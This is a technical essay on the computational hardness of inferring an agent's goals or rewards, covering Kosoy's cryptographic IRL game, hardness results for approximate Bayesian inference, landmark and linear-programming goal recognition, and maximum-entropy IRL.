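An observer with unlimited computation would learn α from a single episode. It could encrypt possible messages until a result matched the unopened encrypted message, then subtract the matching message's parity from 1 to get α. This takes at most 16 attempts for 4-bit messages, but could take 2¹⁰⁰ for 100-bit messages, far more than any computer could make. The record has probability zero under the wrong value of α, so exact Bayesian inference would give the right value a posterior of 1.

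The unopened message is missing from the observer's record, as the hidden steps were in the corridor example. Filling this gap would take one number for each of the 2ⁿ possible messages, rather than one per square of the corridor.

The gamemaster has to know α to hide it. If it picked t₁ and t₂ without regard to α, the two parities would be independent coin tosses, and at least one would equal α in 75% of episodes. The opened message would have parity α in those episodes, so a few dozen episodes would be enough to infer the bit. The gamemaster instead chooses the strings so that they exactly cancel the evidence in the actor's choice. This has no counterpart in Ng and Russell's version of IRL, because their transition probabilities don't depend on the unknown reward.

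### What the adversary adds

With only the reward described so far, many strategies are equally good for the actor. For instance, it could encrypt the same message every time, or always open the first message when neither parity equals α. An actor who wanted to help could use this freedom to send α in code. Two penalties discourage this. The actor loses a point if the adversary correctly guessed the parity of a selection of bits from y₁ and y₂. When the opened message doesn't have parity α, the actor also loses a point if the adversary guessed which message it would open. Any pattern in the actor's choices helps the adversary, so the actor has to randomise.

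Under the post's rules as written, the adversary can cheat by selecting no bits and guessing 0, which is always correct. Requiring at least one bit fixes this. The error doesn't affect the case of an observer who only watches, where Kosoy considers the adversary secondary.

An actor who knows α can expect 3/2 points for opening messages, minus 1/2 and 1/4 for the two penalties, which leaves 3/4 per episode. An observer who takes over and acts on the wrong value of α can expect 0. Guessing α therefore yields 3/8 on average, and a fast observer who has watched a million episodes can't expect noticeably more in the first episode it plays.

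### Hard in typical cases

Finding the best combination of goals is NP-hard in the worst case, but the hard networks might be rare. In Kosoy's environment, every fast observer does little better than guessing on ordinary runs of the game. There are only two candidate rewards, so the difficulty doesn't come from searching over goals. Planning is also easy, since the actor's best strategy takes a few encryptions and two parities, so giving the observer a perfect planner wouldn't help.

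This stronger conclusion needs a stronger assumption. Public-key encryption can't exist if P = NP, but nobody has shown that P ≠ NP is enough for it to exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that a cryptographic lower bound is only as strong as its assumption and the distribution that the scheme generates. Kosoy also considers a weaker assumption, under which some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but no private keys make reversing them easy. The result still holds, but the gamemaster then needs a lot of computation to read the actor's messages.

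The technique has long been used in the theory of learning from labelled examples, and *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) traces the use of public-key cryptography for this purpose to Kearns and Valiant. Results of this kind rule out every efficient learner, whatever form its predictions take. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025), they also prove more than is needed to show that a class of functions is hard to learn. It is enough that the learner fails on one function in the class, whereas the cryptographic proofs give a way of drawing functions at random so that most of them are hard. That paper derives limits on learning from NP-hardness alone, but only by also taking into account how many examples the learner uses.

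### Is the game too contrived?

One commenter on the post wrote that it is no surprise that a hostile environment can prevent you from learning. The reply was that this isn't obvious in advance, because some algorithms learn well in adversarial environments by randomising their choices. This is a fair defence of the result as mathematics, but it doesn't show that anything similar happens outside the game.

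Kosoy's actor maximises its reward and has no wish to keep α secret; the gamemaster conceals it. In *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, the actor and the observer have opposite aims, so the actor has a reason to mask its objective.

Another reader argued that computational complexity blocks people in practice only when someone has deliberately made a problem hard, as in cryptography. SAT solvers, which are programs that search for true/false values satisfying a formula, are useful even though their problem is NP-hard. People who need a short route through many cities are content with one that is nearly the shortest. The reader accepted that guarantees should cover realistic environments, but thought that learning complicated preferences in a world without an adversary was a very different task.

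One part of the defence was that complexity gets in people's way all the time, since a program that quickly solved any SAT instance would automate mathematical proof and most electronic design, and would solve protein folding. The protein folding example is now weaker. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) lists it among the tasks on which deep learning has reached or passed human-level performance, and deep learning did so without a fast method for SAT. This supports the reader's view that problems from nature can have a structure that worst-case theory misses.

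A second part of the argument was that a nearly shortest route is almost as good as the shortest, while a small error about someone's values might be catastrophic. If that is right, success in finding routes is weak evidence about IRL. But the claim about human values is an assumption, and nothing in the construction supports it.

The third part of the defence relied on a result by Impagliazzo and Levin. If cryptography is possible at all, NP-complete problems are hard on average under some almost uniform distributions, so hard instances need not look peculiar. The defence concluded that a problem has to be special to avoid hard instances. That goes further than the theorem, which establishes that such distributions exist but not that everyday behaviour resembles them. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) makes the same distinction for learning in general. Cryptography immediately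 yields hard learning problems, but theorists want to know which natural learning problems are hard.

The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. The defence asked for a definition of a natural class of environments that excludes cases like this one but still allows other agents about as complex as the actor. Nobody offered one. The reader answered that many theorems show that no agent can do well everywhere, and that the environments in which an agent does badly have to behave like a smarter opponent who hates it. The defence replied that, for AI safety, the burden falls on whoever claims that bad environments are exceptional. Its intuition was that IRL in a typical environment would recover some of the important information about the reward but not all of it. The construction shows that no guarantee can cover every polynomial-time environment, but it doesn't show how common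 the bad ones are.

Many hardness results for reinforcement learning hold only because prediction is hard in theory, though deep learning often handles prediction well. Golowich and colleagues therefore ask whether reinforcement learning would stay hard if prediction were easier. In the worlds they study, the learner sees complicated observations, such as images. Each observation determines one of a small number of underlying states, but the learner doesn't know how to decode it. Assuming that a form of learning parity with noise is hard, they construct worlds in which exploring all the reachable states takes far longer than the matching prediction task. The gap can exceed any chosen power of the problem's main size parameters. One can similarly ask whether inference in IRL would stay hard if planning were easy. Kosoy's game shows that it can, though no later paper seems to have extended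 the construction to more natural environments.

### Telling the observer, or taking turns

The observer in the basic game only watches, but a reader pointed out that it could ask the actor to announce α through its next choice of message. The actor would give up one episode's reward to give the observer perfect information. For example, it might open the first message for 0 and the second for 1. If the adversary keeps guessing at random, this lowers the actor's reward by 3/8 of a point on average, which is as much as an observer who knows α gains over a guesser in one episode. Kosoy accepts that an actor who cares enough about the future would make this sacrifice. The setting is then closer to cooperative IRL, in which the actor and the observer both want to maximise the actor's reward and the actor can teach.

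Signalling works here because α is one bit and the actor knows it exactly. The objection to relying on it in general is that people can't formalise their preferences and so can't transmit them to a machine, which is why someone would want to infer preferences from behaviour. Communication can also be a bottleneck. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* proves a lower bound on how much agents must communicate to reach approximate agreement on a set of objectives. Once there are enough agents or objectives, even unlimited computing power doesn't remove this barrier, though it removes the whole difficulty in Kosoy's game.

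The observer could also play some episodes itself. It would then know both parities, because it would have written both messages. Whenever β was 0, the parities would be equal and their shared value would be 1 − α, so the observer would learn α after two episodes on average. To prevent this, the gamemaster sets β to 1 whenever the observer is in control, so that the parities always differ and give no information about α.

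This defence fails if the gamemaster can't tell who is playing, because it then has to use the same probability for β whether the observer watches or plays. To hide α, β must be 1 exactly half the time when the observer watches but always 1 when the observer plays, so an observer who alternates between the two will learn the bit.

Kosoy conjectures that something similar works in any environment if the observer decides at random who is in control and the environment can't detect the switch. The observer would alternate between four modes: acting as if α were 0, acting as if α were 1, handing control to the actor, and playing as well as it can given what it has learned. Comparing the results of the first three would reveal α. In the fourth, the observer could outperform the actor, which pure imitation doesn't allow. Kosoy thinks a polynomial-time method with good guarantees probably exists,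 but leaves the details to future work. Kosoy also acknowledges that no real environment is fully cut off from the mechanism that switches control, but offers a Twitter account that either a human or an AI might be running as a close approximation.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 follow-up, proves a result about shared control in a different model, where a learning agent can at any point let an advisor choose its next action. The advisor knows both the environment and the reward. It may make mistakes, somewhat like a Boltzmann-rational actor, but must make fewer as the agent plans further ahead. Under these and some further assumptions, the agent obtains most of the achievable reward in the long run, even in environments that aren't MDPs or POMDPs.

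A reader explained in a comment how few mistakes the advisor may make. Let t be the number of steps the agent looks ahead and R a measure of the advisor's rationality. The agent asks for help when the loss it expects from acting alone exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold increases the total loss from the agent's own choices, and lowering it increases the loss from the advisor's mistakes. At the best threshold, the agent asks about t^(2/3) times, and each kind of loss is about t^(2/3) ÷ R. The total loss therefore approaches zero only if R grows faster than t^(2/3). If the agent looked a million steps ahead, it would ask roughly 10,000 times, and R would have to be well above 10,000.

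The theorem shows that an agent can learn the reward this way, but it puts no limit on the agent's computing time. The post explicitly leaves computational bounds aside for now, so it doesn't confirm the conjecture about polynomial-time methods. Later work in the same line moved away from unknown rewards. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, from October 2017, Kosoy lets the agent see the reward directly. A 2019 workshop paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2019), uses the advisor to keep the agent out of traps, which are mistakes it could never recover from.

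## Why approximation does not remove the difficulty in general

A common reply to these hardness results is that nobody needs the exact answer. Psychologists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner, such as Chater and Sanborn, argue that people approximate it, for example by sampling a few possibilities or settling for a good enough answer.

Approximation makes some NP-hard problems easy. Kwisthout and van Rooij's *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* gives the example of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a target. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, but a fast program can get within any chosen margin of the best. The paper contrasts this with finding the largest clique in a network, where no fast program can guarantee even a rough answer unless P = NP. In general, goal inference resembles the clique problem, though approximation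 helps under some conditions.

### What "approximate" can mean

Kwisthout distinguishes four kinds of approximate answer. A value approximation is a combination of goals that is nearly as probable as the best one. A structure approximation agrees with the best combination on most of the goals. A rank approximation is one of the best few combinations, say the top ten. An expectation approximation comes from a randomised program that returns the best combination with high probability but may return anything when it fails.

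An approximate answer can be good by one measure and useless by another. Suppose a woman has to buy bread, post a parcel and collect a prescription. She can do each errand in either Easton or Weston, so there are eight combinations, which an observer initially considers equally likely. The observer then sees her buy one return bus ticket but can't see the destination. If all three errands were in Easton, she would certainly buy one return ticket. If all three were in Weston, she would do so with probability 0.96, because she occasionally cycles there. If the errands were split between the towns, she would need two tickets, so the probability of her buying only one is 0.

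| Combination of goals | Posterior probability | Errands that match the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| All three in Easton | 0.51 | 3 |
| All three in Weston | 0.49 | 0 |
| Bread and parcel in Easton, prescription in Weston | 0 | 2 |

The second answer is 96% as probable as the best and ranks second out of eight, but it names the wrong town for every errand. The third is right about two errands, but the single ticket rules it out. A friend who wants to meet her at the chemist's needs the right town, and knowing that an answer is almost as probable as the best doesn't help. The example follows one in *Structure Approximation of Most Probable Explanations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout), where every variable is true in the best explanation and false in the runner-up, however many variables there are.

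### What the theorems rule out

In a 2011 letter, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, objected that psychologists were claiming efficient approximation without proof, and sometimes against proof. They cite Abdelbar and Hedetniemi, who showed in 1998 that finding an explanation with close to the maximum probability is NP-hard. Kwisthout's later work adds results for the other kinds of approximation:

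| Kind of answer | What no fast program can guarantee | Networks for which this is already true |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A probability within a fixed factor of the best, however large the factor | Two values per variable, at most three arrows into each, no observations |
| Structure | The correct value of even one variable, which the program may choose | Three values per variable, at most six arrows into each |
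| Rank | One of the m best answers, for any fixed m | Two values per variable, at most two arrows into each, one observation |
| Expectation | The best answer, with a probability clearly above one half | Two values per variable, at most two arrows into each, one observation |

The first three results assume that P ≠ NP. The last assumes that randomised programs can't quickly solve every problem in NP, which most theorists also believe.

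The proof that structure is hard to approximate starts from a logical formula and builds a network whose variables can be true, false or "neither". In the best explanation, no variable is "neither" if the formula can be satisfied, and every variable is if it can't. One correct value is therefore enough to tell whether the formula can be satisfied. When variables have only two values, tossing a coin for each gets half of them right on average, and Kwisthout shows that no fast program is guaranteed to do better.

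Approximation is a little easier when the possible values of a goal have a natural order. Suppose each goal is one of five stops along a bus route. An observer who always guesses the middle stop is never off by more than two stops, but guaranteeing an average error below one stop is NP-hard.

Kwisthout also states, as a result about absolute differences, that it is NP-hard to find an explanation whose joint probability with the observations exceeds a fixed number. Taken literally, this can't be right when every variable is either observed or being inferred. In that case, a program can quickly find every such explanation by dropping partial combinations whose probability is already too low, as in the tractable cases with low ambiguity. The corresponding result for posterior probabilities, which Kwisthout and colleagues credit to Shimony, avoids this problem.

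### From general networks to goals

These theorems are about Bayesian networks in general, most of which don't describe an actor with goals. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that exact goal inference is NP-hard for the receiver of a message, but they only conjectured that approximation is also hard in their models. However, short arguments from the existing constructions are enough to prove hardness for the four kinds of approximation above.

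At the dinner party, all valid guest lists are equally probable, and every other list has probability 0. An answer even a millionth as probable as the best must therefore be a valid list, so a program that finds value approximations also finds cliques. For rank approximations, one can add four yes/no goals that do not affect the host's behaviour. Each valid list then becomes 16 equally probable combinations, so if a valid list exists, each of the ten most probable combinations contains one.

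Randomisation does not help either. The observer can quickly check any list a randomised program returns and rerun the program until a list passes, so even a program that succeeded once in a thousand runs would give a fast randomised method for Clique. The structure result carries over because the observed variables in Kwisthout's construction depend directly on the variables to be inferred. The observed variables can serve as actions and the variables to be inferred as goals, in a world whose state never changes.

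All these networks contain probabilities of 0 or close to it, whereas a Boltzmann-rational actor takes every action with some nonzero probability. Suppose that the host performs each action with probability 0.88 if its condition holds and 0.12 if it doesn't. Every guest list is then possible, but each observed action whose condition fails makes a list about 7.3 times less probable than a valid one. If the host performs the whole routine ten times, a list that fails one check is about 450 million times less probable than a valid list. A program that always found a list within a factor of a million of the most probable one would therefore still have to find the clique.

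An observer might need only a rough probability for one goal, not the best combination. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a posterior probability in a Bayesian network is also NP-hard. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (1997), they note that this is true even with a single observed variable, but that the result concerns networks whose conditional probabilities may be arbitrarily close to 0. Excluding such extremes helps less when there are many observations, because the noisy host's moderate probabilities multiply into extreme ones.

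Approximate probabilities are also hard to compute for goals. In van Rooij and colleagues' modified dinner party, the answer about one yes/no goal depends on whether a clique exists, so an estimate that was always within 0.4 of the true probability would reveal whether one exists.

### When sampling works

The time that sampling takes is the number of draws multiplied by the time per draw. For a choice between two answers, Kwisthout gives a formula for the number of draws that are enough for a majority vote:

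N ≥ ln(1/δ) ÷ (2(p − ½)²)

Here p is the probability that one draw favours the better answer, and δ is the chance of error the observer will accept. If p is 0.85, ten draws give 90% confidence. In the errands example p is about 0.51, and the observer needs about 11,000 draws for the same confidence. The formula does not depend on the size of the network, so a sharply peaked posterior needs few draws even when there are thousands of variables.

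However, drawing from a peaked posterior can still be hard. At the dinner party the only valid list has a posterior of 1, so a single draw from the posterior would find it. The simplest way to get such a draw is to draw a list from the prior and keep it only if a host with that list would have acted as observed. With three guests, one draw in 512 is kept on average. With ten guests out of a hundred neighbours and only one suitable group, about one in 10²¹ is kept. Other samplers move towards probable answers in small steps, and Kwisthout notes that some of these always reach the best answer eventually but may need exponential time.

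Drawing samples is easy when nothing has been observed, because a program can run the network forwards, from causes to effects. Kwisthout uses this to prove that sampling can succeed where exact calculation is intractable. The theorem applies when the question concerns one yes/no variable that influences nothing else, nothing has been observed, and the probability of "yes" isn't close to one half. An observer who knows how probable each goal is could use this method to predict whether an actor will end up at the café. The method doesn't help the observer work out why the actor went there, because goals influence actions and the actions have been observed.

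Being able to sample from a distribution also doesn't mean you can compute its probabilities. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a post from a university laboratory, points out that, under standard assumptions, some distributions are easy to sample from but hard to compute. For instance, a program that tosses a hundred coins is easy to run, but finding the exact probability of a given output may require going through all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of tosses.

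When the actor has few goals with few options each and the observer has seen all the actions and states, exact inference is easy, so the observer doesn't need to sample. Sampling becomes useful when there are few goals but many hidden variables, such as what the actor noticed along the way, because the observer can sample settings of those variables instead of summing over all of them.

The difficulty also depends on the shape of the network, in particular its treewidth, which is roughly the number of variables an algorithm has to consider together. If each goal shares actions only with its neighbours in a chain, the algorithm can work through the goals two at a time. In the dinner party with ten guests, each of the 70 goal variables shares an action with every other, so the treewidth is at least 69. Standard methods take time proportional to cᵗ × n for n variables with at most c values and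 treewidth t. With c = 2 and t = 69, that is about 6 × 10²⁰ steps per variable.

Kwisthout proves that low treewidth is necessary for any efficient general-purpose method, whether it computes the exact answer or a value, structure or rank approximation. The proof assumes that solving logical formulas takes time exponential in the number of variables, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The result doesn't rule out special-purpose methods that exploit some other regularity. The theorem about running networks forwards also shows that expectation approximation doesn't always need low treewidth.

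Approximation can help when treewidth is low. Partial MAP, in which the observer asks about only some of the unseen variables, stays hard even on trees. But de Campos gives a method that gets as close to the top probability as required, in time polynomial in the size of the network and the precision, if treewidth and the number of values per variable are both limited. Park and Darwiche found that partial MAP can't be effectively approximated on polytrees, which are networks without loops even if one ignores the direction of the arrows. The two results are compatible because restricting a network's shape to a polytree doesn't limit the number of values per variable.

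### Voting over the hidden variables

Kwisthout and van Rooij ask anyone who claims that approximation makes a Bayesian model tractable to define the kind of approximation, name the quantities that are small in the situations where people do well, prove that the approximation is fast when those quantities are small, and give evidence that they are small in those situations.

Kwisthout and van Rooij analyze a voting method. The program picks a random setting of the hidden variables, finds the best explanation given that setting, and repeats. It then returns the explanation it found most often. Each round is fast if treewidth is low and variables have few values, and few rounds are needed if most settings lead to the same explanation.

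In the example of the driver who flashes her headlights, her other goal has four possible values. If she is trying to read a road sign, the best explanation is that she isn't telling you anything. If she is going to the harbour, the station or home, the best explanation is that your lights are off. The vote therefore favours "your lights are off" by three to one, which agrees with the exact probability of 0.6.

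The agreement is partly luck, because the vote counts every setting equally, regardless of probability. If reading a sign had a posterior of 0.7 and each of the three destinations had 0.1, the vote would still be three to one for "your lights are off", although its probability would be only 0.3.

The evidence that the relevant quantities are small is the weakest part of the case. Kwisthout and van Rooij argue that low treewidth stops machine-learning programs from fitting accidental patterns in their data, and that people seem to avoid this overfitting too. This suggests that people's models may also have low treewidth, but there are other ways to avoid overfitting. Kwisthout and van Rooij also say they know of no study confirming that most hidden variables are irrelevant in people's own beliefs.

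Kwisthout has tested a refined version of the vote in simulations. It adds up the probabilities exactly over the hidden variables that matter most and samples only the others. The relevance of a hidden variable is the share of settings of the other hidden variables for which changing it changes the best explanation. Kwisthout generated 100 random networks of 40 variables, each with two to four values, and chose five variables to explain and five to observe in each. That left 30 hidden variables and an average of about 209 candidate explanations. Nine networks dropped out because of memory limits or hardware failure. For the other 91, Kwisthout took 100 samples per condition and compared the winner of the vote with the true best explanation:

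| Hidden variables summed exactly | Average number | Probability relative to the best | Average rank | Variables wrong, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.66 | 25.9 | 2.05 |
| The five most relevant | 5 | 0.82 | 10.7 | 1.30 |
| Relevance above 0.5 | 11.3 | 0.87 | 5.4 | 0.87 |
| Relevance above 0 | 16.4 | 0.92 | 4.1 | 0.75 |

Summing exactly over only five of the 30 hidden variables improves all three measures considerably. Without any exact summing, the winning explanation is on average two-thirds as probable as the best one but gets two in five variables wrong. The gap between how probable an explanation is and how many variables it gets right therefore also appears in networks not designed to show it.

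The number of samples needed varied widely between networks. In one network, 83% of the samples gave the same explanation, and 13 samples were enough for 95% confidence. In another, the most frequent explanation came up in just over 3% of the samples, and identifying it would take a very large number of samples.

The results are encouraging for networks of this size, but the probabilities were random numbers rather than the output of a planner, and the networks were small enough to solve exactly for comparison. The program also had to estimate first which variables were relevant. Kwisthout found that mistakes in this estimate made the results worse only gradually in one example, where summing over the 25 least relevant variables worked about as well as summing over the five most relevant.

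A network built for monitoring patients under anaesthesia gives a less artificial example. After two alarming readings, the best diagnosis has a probability of 0.58 and the next best has 0.11. If the program sums over eight of the 13 hidden variables, every setting of the other five yields the best diagnosis, so one sample of those five is enough to find it.

### Sampling as a theory of the mind

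Supporters of sampling don't have to claim it works on every network. Chater, Tenenbaum and Yuille (2006) and Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010) propose it as an account of how people reason, and people make mistakes. Kwisthout and van Rooij also cite Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2009), who suggest that a few samples are sometimes enough for a reasonable decision.

Suppose one goal has a posterior probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. An observer who always picks the more probable goal is right 70% of the time. One who relies on a single sample from the posterior is right 58% of the time, and one who takes the majority of three samples is right 61% of the time. If each sample takes effort, stopping after the first may be sensible. But these figures apply only if the observer can sample from the posterior, which is the difficult part in the dinner party example.

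Kwisthout and colleagues agree that brains probably use approximate algorithms, but they object that this alone doesn't explain how people manage in complicated situations. A sampling program that is fast and accurate on some inputs doesn't make the hardness results irrelevant, because the model it is supposed to approximate covers all inputs. Kwisthout and colleagues recommend restricting the model to the inputs on which approximation is tractable, the same remedy that van Rooij and colleagues proposed for exact inference.

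Another defence is that Bayesian models are meant to explain why people's judgments are sensible, not to describe a calculation in the head. On this view, people only behave as if they had applied Bayes' rule. In reply, *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright, Kwisthout and Wareham, 2018) considers five meanings of "as if" and concludes that none frees a model from the need to be tractable.

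Some process in the brain has to produce the judgments. If its answers matched the model's on every possible input, the process would be solving an NP-hard problem. If a computer could also simulate it efficiently, it could be fast only if P = NP. A defender can reasonably reply that the answers match only in everyday situations, but must then say which situations those are, which again restricts the model.

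## Replacing exact planning with cheaper estimates

People who build goal recognition programs seldom prove that an estimate is close to the exact answer. They pick a quantity that is quick to compute and test how often it identifies the right goal. Methods based on landmarks or linear programs still use a list of goals, but they don't compute the two optimal plans per goal that the cost-difference method needs. Similarly, IRL methods can save computation by not solving a new planning problem for every reward the observer tries.

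### Landmarks

A landmark for a goal is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal, or an action that every such plan must include. For instance, every plan for flying a box to another city has the box inside a plane at some point. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) scores each candidate goal by how many of its landmarks the actor has already achieved.

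The program receives a compact description of the world, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. Finding every landmark is PSPACE-complete, so the program looks for only some of them, using a method that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2004. It works in a simplified world where actions never make a fact false, so the program can check in polynomial time whether a goal is reachable. If B is a landmark and every action that produces B requires A, then A may be a landmark too. To check, the program deletes all actions that produce A and tests whether the goal is still reachable in the simplified world. If it isn't, the goal can't be reached without A in the original world either, so A is a landmark.

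The running time is of order

E + (number of goals × number of observed actions × number of landmarks per goal),

where E is the time for finding the landmarks. With 20 goals, 15 observed actions and 16 landmarks per goal, the scoring takes about 4,800 comparisons.

In an example from Pereira and colleagues, an actor stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. The observer sees the actor lift E off A and put it on D. The goal RED has four parts, and the actor has achieved 1 of 1 landmarks for having nothing on R, 1 of 3 for having R on E, 3 of 3 for having E on D, and 1 of 3 for having D on the table. These shares average 0.67. Another version weights each landmark by its rarity, so a landmark shared by two goals counts half as much as one that belongs to a single goal.

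| Goal | Landmarks achieved | Average over the goal's parts | Weighted by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 6 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| BED | 5 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| SAD | 5 of 11 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

RED comes first on every measure. The plain count puts BED ahead of SAD, and the other two put SAD ahead of BED.

Once the actor has achieved a landmark, it stays counted, so the observer can't distinguish an actor who is still heading for a goal from one who has turned back. In the seven-square corridor, the landmarks for goal B are the middle square and the three squares to its right. Suppose the actor takes two steps right and then three steps left. Inverse planning gives goal A a probability of 0.88, because the actor has moved one square towards it overall. But the actor has achieved three of B's four landmarks and only two of A's, so the landmark score is higher for B.

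Landmarks also provide little information about movement in open space. On a 17-by-9 grid without walls, the actor can avoid any single square between the start and the goal, so the only landmarks are the starting square and the goal itself. All the goals therefore tie until the actor reaches one.

Pereira and colleagues prove that the correct goal always gets the top score, possibly tied with others, if the observer sees every action without errors and no candidate goal is part of another. This guarantee adds little, because simulating a fully observed plan already shows which goals the actor achieved. Simulation can even break ties between landmark scores. For example, if an actor walks to B and then back to A, both goals get the top landmark score, but simulation shows that the actor ended at A.

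In tests on 15 kinds of planning problem, recognition by landmarks took at most about 0.7 seconds, while Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method took up to the time limit of 1,200 seconds. On problems about robots moving containers around a dock, the landmark method was up to about 2,900 times as fast. It was also often more accurate, particularly when the program returned every goal that scored within 20 percentage points of the best. When the observer saw 30% or less of the actions, however, the landmark method did no better than the other methods on most kinds of problem, and sometimes did worse, because few of the visible actions involved a landmark.

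### Counting actions and ignoring their order

Meneguzzi and colleagues start from the same input but estimate the cost of a plan. For each goal, their program has one variable per action, which counts how many times the actor uses it. The program minimises the total cost subject to conditions that every real plan satisfies. If every plan has to include at least one action from a certain set, the counts for that set must add up to at least 1. Other conditions can track changes. For example, if a box starts closed and has to end up open, the actor must open it once more than they close it. The program also requires each action to occur at least as often as the observer saw it.

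Every plan that fits the observations meets these conditions, so the minimum is never higher than the lowest cost of any such plan. It may be lower, because counts that meet the conditions may not correspond to any possible plan. Finding the best whole-number counts is NP-hard in general, so the program also allows fractions, which makes it a linear program solvable in polynomial time. Fractions can lower the estimate further. Suppose every plan needs at least one of the actions a and b, at least one of b and c, and at least one of a and c. A real plan needs at least two actions, but the linear program can use half of each of the three, for a total of 1.5.

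The program solves two linear programs for each goal, one with the observations and one without, and returns the goals with the smallest difference between the two costs. Because both costs are underestimates, the difference can be too high or too low.

The counts leave out the order of the actions. Suppose the actor's goal is either to leave the box open or to leave it closed. The box starts closed. The observer misses the actor opening it, then sees the actor close it and later open it again.

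| Goal | Cheapest plan | Cheapest plan that fits | Extra cost | Extra cost from counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box open | 1 | 3 (open, close, open) | 2 | 2 |
| Box closed | 0 | 4 (open, close, open, close) | 4 | 2 |

The exact method favours "open", but the counts leave "open" and "closed" tied. One opening and one closing are enough to satisfy the conditions for "closed", although no plan can use them in the order the observer saw.

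Ignoring order makes it easier to handle errors in the record. The observer estimates the fraction ε of observations that are wrong, and the program may ignore that fraction, rounded down to a whole number. In one example, one of the eight observations is false. Without observations, each of the two goals has a cost of 3. If the program has to match all eight observations, the costs are 13 and 11, so it picks the second goal. With ε = 0.2, it may ignore one observation. The costs fall to 7 and 9, and it correctly picks the first goal.

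*An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi, Miotto and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used the estimated costs to judge how much of the plan the observer had missed. If the lowest estimate for any goal is 20 actions and the observer has seen five, about three quarters of the plan is missing. The program then accepts any goal whose estimated cost is up to 75% above the lowest. This makes it less likely to reject the correct goal when there are few observations, but it can return a long list of goals.

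The 2024 tests cover 12 kinds of problem and 8,288 goal recognition tasks. For each task, an ordinary planner worked out a reference set of goals that fit the observations. The score is the number of goals in both the reference set and the program's answer, divided by the number in either. The table gives average scores, with average times in brackets.

| Observed plan | Planner-based method | Landmarks | Linear programs |
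|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, no errors | 0.77 (0.29 s) | 0.70 (about 0 s) | 0.80 (0.63 s) |
| Optimal, with errors | 0.35 (0.18 s) | 0.61 (about 0 s) | 0.68 (0.63 s) |
| Suboptimal, no errors | 0.74 (0.37 s) | 0.70 (about 0 s) | 0.77 (0.63 s) |
| Suboptimal, with errors | 0.34 (0.21 s) | 0.61 (about 0 s) | 0.69 (0.63 s) |

Linear programs help most when the observer sees little of the plan. With 10% of an optimal plan visible and no errors, they score 0.71, the same as the planner-based method, while landmarks score 0.37. With the whole plan visible, landmarks score slightly higher than linear programs, 0.93 to 0.91.

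The planner-based method scores only 0.89 on complete, error-free records of optimal plans, although the reference sets also come from optimal plans. One possible reason is that Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 version breaks ties that the reference sets keep. Its score collapses when there are errors, partly because it had to find a plan that included the false observations, whereas the linear programs could ignore 20% of the observations, roughly the rate at which the experimenters had added false ones. The linear programs also do poorly on very short records. If there are three true observations and one false one, 20% of four rounds down to zero, so the program has to match all four.

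Meneguzzi and colleagues' average times show that their method is slower than the planner-based one, although they report that it is twice as fast. Solving the linear programs takes one or two hundredths of a second, and preparation takes nearly all the rest of the time. The total time hardly changes with the number of observations, whereas the planner-based method takes longer as observations are added. On complete records of suboptimal plans, the linear-programming method was slightly faster, at 0.64 seconds against 0.71. It might therefore have a clear advantage on larger problems, but the tests include too few of them to show this.

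### Likelihoods for reward functions

In maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the observer has an explicit MDP, recorded paths and a list of features, such as the number of streets on a main road. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the observer infers the weights. In a world without chance, the model gives each path a probability proportional to exp(total reward). This distribution has the highest entropy of all those whose expected feature totals match the actor's averages, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those totals.

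To fit the weights, the program compares the actor's average total for each feature with the total that the model predicts. It raises the weight if the actor's total is higher and lowers it if the actor's total is lower. Small enough steps lead to the best weights because every local maximum is also a global one. Predicting the totals requires summing over all paths, which dynamic programming can do in on the order of T × A × S² operations for paths of T steps. The program has to repeat this after every adjustment, so 200 adjustments take 200 rounds of planning. Maximum entropy gives the observer a principled way to choose among the many rewards that fit, but the program still has to plan, and S is still exponential in the size of a compact description.

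Since only the average totals matter, the observer can't distinguish some very different actors. Suppose one walker always takes a route with five streets on a main road, and another alternates between a route with none and a route with ten. If their other average totals also agree, the observer infers the same reward for both.

Under this model, the actor is also drawn to options that leave many ways to continue. Suppose there is one way home to the left and ten to the right, all equally long. The 11 paths are equally probable, so the model predicts a right turn with probability 10/11, or about 0.91. The Boltzmann-rational rule from the corridor compares only the best plan in each direction, and these are equally long, so it gives 0.5. If the actor turns left half the time, an observer who uses maximum entropy will infer that something on the left is worth an extra ln 10, or about 2.3.

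When outcomes depend on chance, Ziebart and colleagues' formula weights each path by exp(total reward) times the probability of the outcomes along it. This makes the actor look too optimistic, as though it could influence those outcomes. Suppose buying a lottery ticket gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, while not buying one gives 1. The weight for buying is 0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99 × e⁰, about 221, and the weight for not buying is e, about 2.7. The model therefore predicts that the actor buys a ticket with probability 0.99.

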